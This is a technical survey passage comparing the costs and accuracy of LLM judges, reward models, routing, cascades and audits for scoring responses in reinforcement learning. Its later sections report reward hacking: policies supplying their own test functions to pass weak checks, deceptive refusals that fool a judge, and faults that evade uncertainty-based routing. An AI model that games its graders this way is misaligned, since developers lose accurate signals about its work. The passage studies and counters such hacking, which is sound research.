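The same study from Meta and Yale gives unusually full compute figures for a judge that writes out its reasoning. The researchers used four machines with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each to train the policy, and another four to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. That is 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them reserved for the judge, even though it had only 4 or 8 billion parameters.

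Training the judge beforehand took additional compute. One pass through the labelled examples took about 10 hours on eight GPUs. The judges that didn't reason needed one or two passes, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. The reasoning judges needed two or three passes, then 100 to 200 steps of GRPO on 32 GPUs, or roughly 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours in total. A trained reasoning judge therefore needs a lot of compute both before and during policy training.

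Training a judge that didn't reason, the study's nearest equivalent to a distilled reward model, used no more compute than running the reasoning judge's 32 GPUs for five hours of a 120-hour run. Saving that compute helps little if the policy soon exploits the non-reasoning judge, as it did in these experiments.

A reasoning judge uses most of its compute to generate text. The table's totals are the 8-billion-parameter judge's average reasoning lengths on test examples multiplied by the number of verdicts in 1,200 steps. The study gives a batch size of 1,024, with eight responses per prompt, but doesn't specify whether the 1,024 are responses or prompts, so the table has a column for each.

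| Reasoning per verdict | If a step has 1,024 responses | If a step has 8,192 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 53 million tokens | 425 million tokens |
| 200 tokens | 246 million tokens | 2.0 billion tokens |
| 982 tokens | 1.2 billion tokens | 9.7 billion tokens |

By comparison, if gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was as long as that of the student that imitated it most fully, its roughly 164,000 training labels took about 160 million tokens. One policy run with long reasoning would take 7 to 60 times as many. Shortening the reasoning would save money, but policies exploited the judges with shorter reasoning more severely.

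### Verdicts of a single token

A judge can avoid writing altogether if developers read its verdict from the probabilities of the next token, as in d-RLAIF. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much time this saves. They show the judge a mathematics problem and a solution, ask whether the solution is correct, and compute

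$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No})}{\tau}\right),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the score responds to the judge's confidence. Scores below a chosen threshold become zero. If the judge gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No", the score is 0.67 at a temperature of 1 and 0.59 at a temperature of 2.

The researchers tested several scorers on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. The table shows how long each scorer took on a single GPU for 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It also shows how often each scorer gave the correct solution the higher score, on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a similar set.

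| Scorer | Time, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, yes or no | 49 s | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, score from 1 to 10 with a general rubric | 152 s | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, score from 1 to 10 with a reference solution | 360 s | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Galactica 6.7B, trained to recognize correct solutions | 56 s | 87.5% | 80.5% |

The last scorer is a reward model that wasn't distilled from a judge. It took slightly longer than the single-token judge, which supports the idea that distillation saves nothing per response when the judge is small and outputs only one token. It was about as accurate as that judge on GSM8K, the data it was trained for, and clearly worse on SVAMP. On competition problems, where Qwen3.5 9B was the judge, the yes-or-no verdicts took 34 seconds and the rubric scores took 117 seconds.

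A policy with 125 million parameters solved 33.1% of GSM8K's test problems after training on the single-token judge's scores for a large set of unlabelled problems, compared with 30.5% after training with an answer key on the smaller original set. But in some runs that relied on the judge alone, accuracy collapsed while the reward stayed high. Adding problems with known answers prevented this.

Shen and colleagues also trained the policy on the same large set with an answer key that a model wrote once, so that a program could check each response without a judge. With GPT-4's answers, the policy reached 36.0%, better than with the single-token judge. With answers that Qwen3 8B gave without reasoning, about half of which disagreed with the dataset's own, it reached only 28.9%. Answers generated once by a strong model can therefore work better than constant feedback from a weak one, at least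 where a program can compare answers.

### Paying for a more accurate verdict

Developers can also use extra compute on each verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this with small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results, averaged over the benchmark's four categories. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to a plain verdict without reasoning.

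| Addition to a plain verdict | Gain in accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | 10.5 points | 1.8× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 points | 1.4× |
| Rubric | 4.9 points | 1.3× |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 4.5 points | 8.2× |
| Several verdicts combined | 0.9 points | 3.0× |

Reasoning gained the most and used much less compute than the worked examples or the combined verdicts, though the test didn't give each design equal compute. The figure for reference answers presumably leaves out the work of writing them. On safety questions, the rubric used less compute than reasoning and was more accurate, at 95.3% compared with 87.7%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the safety questions and the difficult chat questions even with reasoning.

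Counting operations understates the cost of reasoning. A GPU can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate a reply one token at a time, and the providers in Lail and Markham's price list charge five or six times as much for output as for input. With the 800-token prompt, lengthening the reply from one token to 982 multiplies the number of tokens processed by 2.2 and the price of the call, at GPT-5.4's rates, by more than eight.

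Lail and Markham found a much larger benefit from repeated verdicts than Jayarao and colleagues did. They asked judges to score four responses to each of 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and counted a judge as correct only if the best response alone received the top score. Averaging eight scores per response instead of taking one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one, because the provider charged for the prompt only once. Three scores gave about 70% of the gain and, by the same pricing, would cost about 2.1 times as much as one.

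Ties probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. When GPT-5.4 gave one score per response, 20.4% of the prompts ended in a tie, which counted as an error. With eight scores per response, 4.5% did. A judge that chooses between two responses has no such ties. Developers who can read the judge's probabilities might avoid some ties with a single call by using the expected score.

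Lail and Markham also found that adding one sentence telling the judge what to focus on, such as whether the mathematical steps are correct, gained 3.0 points at almost no cost. With that sentence and eight scores, GPT-5.4 mini matched the full model's eight-score accuracy of 81.5% at about a quarter of the price. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 verdict. Both studies measured agreement with benchmark labels, so neither shows whether the extra accuracy produces a better policy. Lail and Markham switched reasoning off and note that it might replace some of the benefit of averaging.

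Extra verdicts are easier to afford when the judge only labels data for a reward model. With the 800-token prompt and 60-token replies, eight replies cost 3.2 times as much as one. At eight verdicts each, the labels would cost about $1,700, less than the $2,710 it costs to score every summary once during a single training run. Eight verdicts on every summary during training would cost about $8,600.

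### Delays, outside providers and upkeep

Judge calls take time as well as money. Developers who train a reward model can collect the judge's labels in any order before they train the policy, so no GPUs sit idle waiting for a particular label. With a judge in the training loop, the policy can't learn from a group of responses until the judge has scored them. If judging adds 10 seconds to each of 12,000 steps, the run takes about 33 hours longer. Developers can reduce the delay by judging each response as soon as the policy finishes it, or by adding GPUs for the judge, but those GPUs are idle when there is nothing to judge.

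A judge on another company's servers carries further risks. Lail and Markham warn that Microsoft's Azure service can silently change which deployment answers a request, and they didn't measure how much their results would vary from one collection to another. Even at a temperature of 0, which should make a model's replies identical, repeated scores differed enough that averaging them added 4.6 points. Azure's content filters also blocked some requests, so GPT-5.4 scored only 1,729 of the 1,753 prompts in the basic test. In a training run, the developer would have to decide what reward to give such responses. If the filters mostly stop harmful text, the missing scores would be for the responses where a safety reward matters most.

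Developers who distil a reward model face these risks only while the judge is labelling. They can check the labels and repeat any failed calls before training. But if they need more labels months later, the provider may have changed or withdrawn the judge, and the new labels may not match the old ones.

Besides the judge calls, a reward model needs someone to generate suitable pairs, train and test the model, watch for staleness, and repeat much of this when the objective changes. At GPT-5.4's prices with 60-token replies, distillation saves about $2,200 on the first run, not counting the cost of training and running the reward model. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that pays for 22 hours of work. With 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, the saving is about $12,600, or 126 hours. Developers who query the judge directly also have to test the prompt, handle failed calls and, if they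 host the judge themselves, keep its servers running. For a small project with a judge that writes little, the difference in working hours could easily matter more than the difference in judge calls.

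## Combining a cheap reward model with an expensive judge

If a reward model ranks most pairs of responses correctly, developers can make fewer judge calls by querying the judge only about the rest. Researchers call this routing, and it requires predicting which pairs the reward model is likely to get wrong before querying the judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the reward model's uncertainty to make this prediction and train policies with the combined reward.

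### Measuring the reward model's uncertainty

Researchers often estimate uncertainty by comparing the scores of several models. This is awkward with ordinary reward models because the zero of their scale is arbitrary, so two of them can give the same response different scores and still agree on every pairwise comparison.

Xu and colleagues therefore train a pairwise reward model, which reads two responses together and estimates the difference in their rewards. Policy training needs nothing more. For a group of $K$ responses, the algorithm they use (RLOO) gives response $i$ the advantage

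$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j),$$

which contains only differences.

To measure uncertainty, they replace the model's last layer with one that tracks how far a pair lies from the training pairs. The uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features computed from the pair, $\lambda$ is a constant, and the matrix $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well. A familiar pair has an uncertainty close to 1, and an unfamiliar one has a higher value. The model also divides its estimated difference by $u$, so its estimates for unfamiliar pairs are more cautious.

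This measure does not depend on how close the two responses are in quality. Two equally good responses of a familiar kind get a difference near zero and a low uncertainty, so the reward model scores the pair without the judge. Xu and colleagues reason that a judge would add little there, because more data can't determine which of two equally good responses is better.

Pairs above a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, which picks a winner or declares a tie. Its verdict replaces the reward model's estimated difference with 2, −2 or 0. The advantage formula combines these values with the reward model's estimates for the other pairs, so a single policy update uses both.

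### One group of responses and a judge budget

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the flatmates' quarrel, and the threshold is 1.30. The numbers are invented. A positive difference favours the first summary in the pair.

| Pair | Reward model's difference | Uncertainty | Judge's choice | Difference used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 1.12 | | 0.4 |
| A and C | −0.9 | 1.41 | A | 2.0 |
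| A and D | 1.0 | 1.15 | | 1.0 |
| B and C | −1.2 | 1.36 | B | 2.0 |
| B and D | 0.6 | 1.10 | | 0.6 |
| C and D | 1.6 | 1.25 | | 1.6 |

The reward model scores summary C highest, but the judge ranks it below both A and B. How much this disagreement affects the policy depends on how many of the two uncertain pairs the budget covers. With one call, the judge compares only the most uncertain pair, A and C.

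| Summary | Advantage with no calls | With one call | With two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| B | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| C | 1.23 | 0.27 | −0.80 |
| D | −1.07 | −1.07 | −1.07 |

With one call, training still reinforces C slightly. It takes both calls to discourage it.

Xu and colleagues used batches of 256 prompts with four responses each, which gave 1,536 pairs of responses. A threshold of 1.30 sent 9.0% of pairs to the judge, about 138 per batch, or roughly one call for every two prompts. Their hosted judge accepted 200 requests a minute, so the calls caused little delay. They suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of calls within such a rate limit.

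### Routing by uncertainty and routing at random

The reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on 6,766 human preferences from HelpSteer2-Preference. Routing would work the same way if it had been trained on a judge's labels instead.

On RewardBench, the reward model alone chose correctly in 87.3% of pairs and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, in 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 91.6% accuracy, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the reward model alone reached 68.0% and the judge alone 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs to the judge gave 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the pairs were chosen at random.

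DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took more time with uncertainty routing than with random routing. Routing by uncertainty was still more accurate when both took the same time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. Random routing sent 42.5% of pairs in 541 seconds and was 1.5 points less accurate.

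Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,456 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the reward | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| Reward model alone | 0 | 28.1% | 25.40% |
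| Routed by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| Routed by uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% |
| Routed by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| Routed at random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| Routed at random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% |
| Routed at random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing in all six comparisons, but the effects were small. On Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, the best routed policy scored 1.7 points higher than the policy trained with the reward model alone. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the routed policies scored 7.63 to 7.71 out of 10, compared with 7.65 for the reward-model-only policy. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained entirely on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of querying the judge directly was achieved with these few calls.

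### Verdicts on different scales

At the lowest call rate, random routing did worse than making no calls on Arena-Hard (26.5% against 28.1%), even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. This could be chance, or it could come from mixing two kinds of verdict, because the judge's choice counts as a difference of 2 no matter how much better the preferred response is.

A difference of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence under the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, training discourages summary C only if each verdict counts for more than 0.8. If each verdict counted for 0.5, C would have an advantage of 0.20. Developers choose how much a verdict counts, and that choice can determine which responses the policy learns to write.

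One remedy would be to ask the judge how likely each response is to be the better one and convert the answer to a difference. A probability of 70% would become $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that GPT-5's stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities of its verdict tokens. The study tested the judge's choices between finished responses and did not train any policies.

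Mixing pointwise scores is riskier. Suppose four responses are equally good and the reward model gives three of them 0.5. It is uncertain about the fourth, which goes to a judge whose rescaled scores are 0.3 higher, so that response gets 0.8. GRPO cancels an offset only if it applies to the whole group, so it reinforces the fourth response, and the policy learns to write responses that make the reward model uncertain. Pairwise verdicts avoid this problem because a judge can't favour both responses in a pair.

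Pairwise verdicts also produce fewer ties than separate scores. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 could score responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, its separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while its direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. Choosing responses by direct comparison captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 21.1% when choosing by score.

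### Improving the cheap scorer with written feedback

In Xu and colleagues' method, each of the judge's verdicts corrects the reward for one pair but doesn't change the reward model. They mention retraining the reward model on the verdicts as a possible extension. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Ye and Benton, describes a method in which the cheap model supplies all of the reward and the expensive model is used only to teach the cheap one.

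The policy and the cheap scorer (the proxy) both start as Claude Haiku 4.5. The policy writes research plans, and the proxy grades them. The expert, Claude Opus 4.5, critiques a sample of plans in detail and scores each out of 100. The researchers periodically update the proxy with the expert's critiques of the policy's latest plans.

Ye and Benton measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered,

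$$\frac{R_{\text{method}}-R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{direct}}-R_{\text{start}}},$$

where each $R$ is the average score from Opus, and "direct" refers to a policy trained on Opus's own scores. Direct training raised the average by 18 points and took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments.

| How the proxy learns | Share of gap recovered | Expert judgments |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't; Haiku grades with Opus's prompt | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
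| The researchers rewrite its prompt, using a rubric based on Opus's critiques | About 35% | About 30 times fewer than direct training |
| The researchers fine-tune it on Opus's critiques and scores | 100% | About 10 times fewer than direct training |

Rewriting the prompt worked no better than using Haiku unchanged. Fine-tuning closed the gap, even in the version that used fewer judgments, with 3,000 before training and 1,500 more every 250 steps.

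A second experiment, in which Qwen3 8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert, suggests that the critiques matter more than the scores. A proxy fine-tuned on the full critiques recovered the whole gap with a third as many expert judgments as direct training. With the same amount of data, a proxy that learned only to predict the scores was much less robust in training, and the policy was exploiting it within 200 steps of every update. The score-only proxy is a distilled reward model in the usual sense, so the comparison favours trained judges. In a smaller version of the experiment, a proxy trained on the written feedback alone did as well as one trained on feedback and scores.

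Ye and Benton also tested whether it helps to choose the most informative responses for feedback. From a pool of about 100, they picked the responses on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, or those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither rule improved the proxy's agreement with the expert more than choosing at random did, even though the second should have had an unfair advantage, because it required the expert to grade the whole pool first. But they put the chosen responses into prompts, which worked poorly anyway, so choosing responses by uncertainty might still help when developers fine-tune the proxy.

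Haiku, the proxy in this method, costs less to run than Opus but more than a reward model that outputs only a number, because it could write up to 16,000 tokens per grade. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The proxy also learned from Opus, and Opus measured the result, so a recovered gap shows only that Opus rated the plans highly.

### Cascades and combined rewards

A cascade first runs a scorer that uses little compute, then runs one that uses more only if the first gives an uncertain result. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds both into one model based on Qwen3 8B. The model reads two responses and gives a probability for each of the tokens "A" and "B". If those probabilities are close together and other tokens also have noticeable probability, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt and the model reasons at length before choosing.

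The quick verdict took 0.12 seconds and the slow one 27 seconds. Across three benchmarks, the cascade averaged 84.3%, against 84.2% with reasoning on every pair, and generated 22.5% fewer tokens. On JudgeBench, the hardest of the three, it saved only 6.2% of tokens, because the quick verdicts were rarely confident enough to skip reasoning. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) instead has the model produce five short answers in parallel and reason only if too few agree.

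Developers can also route prompts by topic, which requires no uncertainty estimate. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) scores mathematics and competitive programming with programs that check answers or run code instead of with the reward model. When early experiments sent mathematics prompts to the reward model, the policy's score on a competition benchmark fell by 2%.

Where a program can check the answer, a judge can still assess the reasoning. *SAIL-RL* (2025) combines the two with the reward

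$$R=0.9\,(R_{\text{judge}}\times R_{\text{think}}\times R_{\text{answer}})+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

The first factor records whether the policy chose correctly between reasoning and answering at once, the second whether its reasoning was sound, and the third whether its answer was correct. If the factors were added, a wrong answer with persuasive reasoning could still earn part of the reward. Multiplying them also limits the reward for a lucky guess to at most 0.1 on a problem that needed reasoning. But a correct answer also earns at most 0.1 if the judge wrongly rejects sound reasoning.

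### Errors that never reach the judge

Routing by uncertainty can't correct an error when the reward model's uncertainty is low. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and count how often it happened. Their cascade judged 5,687 of 14,632 pairs without reasoning and got 214 of them wrong. Reasoning would have corrected 64 of those errors, or 0.44% of all pairs.

Xu and colleagues' RM-Bench results are less reassuring. Their reward model did worse than chance on the benchmark's hard subset, which tests whether a scorer can ignore style. The last column shows how much of the judge's advantage over the reward model the routing captured.

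| RM-Bench subset | Reward model | 44% of all pairs routed by uncertainty | Judge on every pair | Share of the advantage captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 77% |
| Hard | 44.9% | 65.3% | 78.9% | 60% |

Routing helped least where the reward model was most often wrong. An attractive style may mislead the reward model without making the pair look unfamiliar. If so, the model's uncertainty stays low, the pair doesn't go to the judge, and the error remains.

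Both sets of figures come from fixed benchmarks, whose responses did not come from a policy trained to exploit the scorer. In training, a rare error can become common. Suppose that 0.44% of a policy's responses initially have a fault that the reward model misses with low uncertainty, and that it scores these responses 1 point above all the others. If the policy then maximizes the reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$, the odds of a faulty response rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}\approx22{,}000$, and faulty responses make up 99% of the policy's output. Responses with faults that raise the uncertainty go to the judge and lose their reward, so training would select for faults that don't raise it.

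No experiment here measures how quickly this happens under routing. Xu and colleagues compared their finished policies on benchmarks, which doesn't show how often the judge would have disagreed with the reward model's confident predictions late in training. Researchers could measure this by having the judge check a random sample of those predictions at several points in the run.

Other ways of measuring uncertainty have a similar weakness. Developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues mathematically that averaging cancels the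 judges' disagreements but leaves their shared errors open to exploitation.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure with several language models as evaluators. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell.

If the cheap scorer is a language model, it could report its uncertainty, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that language models do this unreliably. The paper still treats knowing when to ask for further guidance as a key property of a cheap judge.

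### Auditing responses that earn high rewards

In an audit, the expensive scorer checks some of the responses that the cheap one rewarded. Audits can catch the cheap scorer's confident errors because they select responses by reward, regardless of uncertainty. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which responses to check and what reward to give the bad ones. Its cheap scorer was a weak test of a program and its expensive one was a reliable test. Neither was a language model, but GRPO treats the rewards the same way.

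In one task, Qwen3 4B wrote 16 solutions to each programming problem. A solution that passed the weak test earned a reward of 3.5, and a well-formed solution that failed it earned 0.5. The model had already learned to cheat by supplying its own test function, and about a quarter of its solutions were hacks.

Suppose a group contains four hacks and 12 failures. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of 1.68 and each failure −0.56. If the audit catches all four hacks and gives them the 0.5 that a failure gets, every reward in the group is equal and the policy learns nothing from it. Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack −2.5, which is as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. The advantages are then −1.68 for the hacks and 0.56 for the failures, so training discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them without the audit.

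The choice of which groups to audit also matters, because a hack gets a larger advantage when fewer solutions in its group pass. A lone hack among 15 failures has an advantage of 3.75, while a hack in a group with 12 passes has an advantage of only 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first. The table shows how common hacks were in the last 10 of 40 training steps, with an audit budget of about a third of all passing solutions and a reward of −2.5 for caught hacks.

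| Solutions audited | Hacks late in training (three runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single solutions | 46–56% |
| Random groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

The successful method also needed only about half as many audits as the random ones, because there were fewer passing solutions to check once hacking had stopped. It failed with a budget to audit a tenth of the passing solutions and worked with a fifth. The penalty was just as important. In a related test that audited eight groups per step, 46% of solutions were hacks when caught hacks got the same reward as failures, compared with 0.04% when they got the −2.5 penalty.

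A developer would have to adapt this method to have a judge audit a reward model. A reward model's scores have no pass mark, so the developer would need to choose a score above which the judge checks a response. Li and colleagues also assume that the expensive scorer is reliable. gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to deceptive refusals, so it would have approved them in an audit.

Xiaomi uses a similar correction in large training runs for its MiMo-V2.6 models. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a grader sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the advantages are calculated, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, not counting any the grader missed. If a failed attempt also earns zero, this is the weaker of the two corrections that Li and colleagues compared.

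*Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026) describes a way to look for confident errors before the main training run. A policy learns to exploit a frozen reward model, while an auditor learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During the main run, the auditor reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits.

Audits can also help developers find when a policy began to cheat. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking responses from throughout training, not only the latest high-scoring ones. In three case studies, an AI agent sampled widely across the run, found a suspicious pattern and narrowed down when it first appeared. These hacks left visible traces, such as repeated words or templates. Subtler hacks may require a stronger judge or human reviewers to detect.
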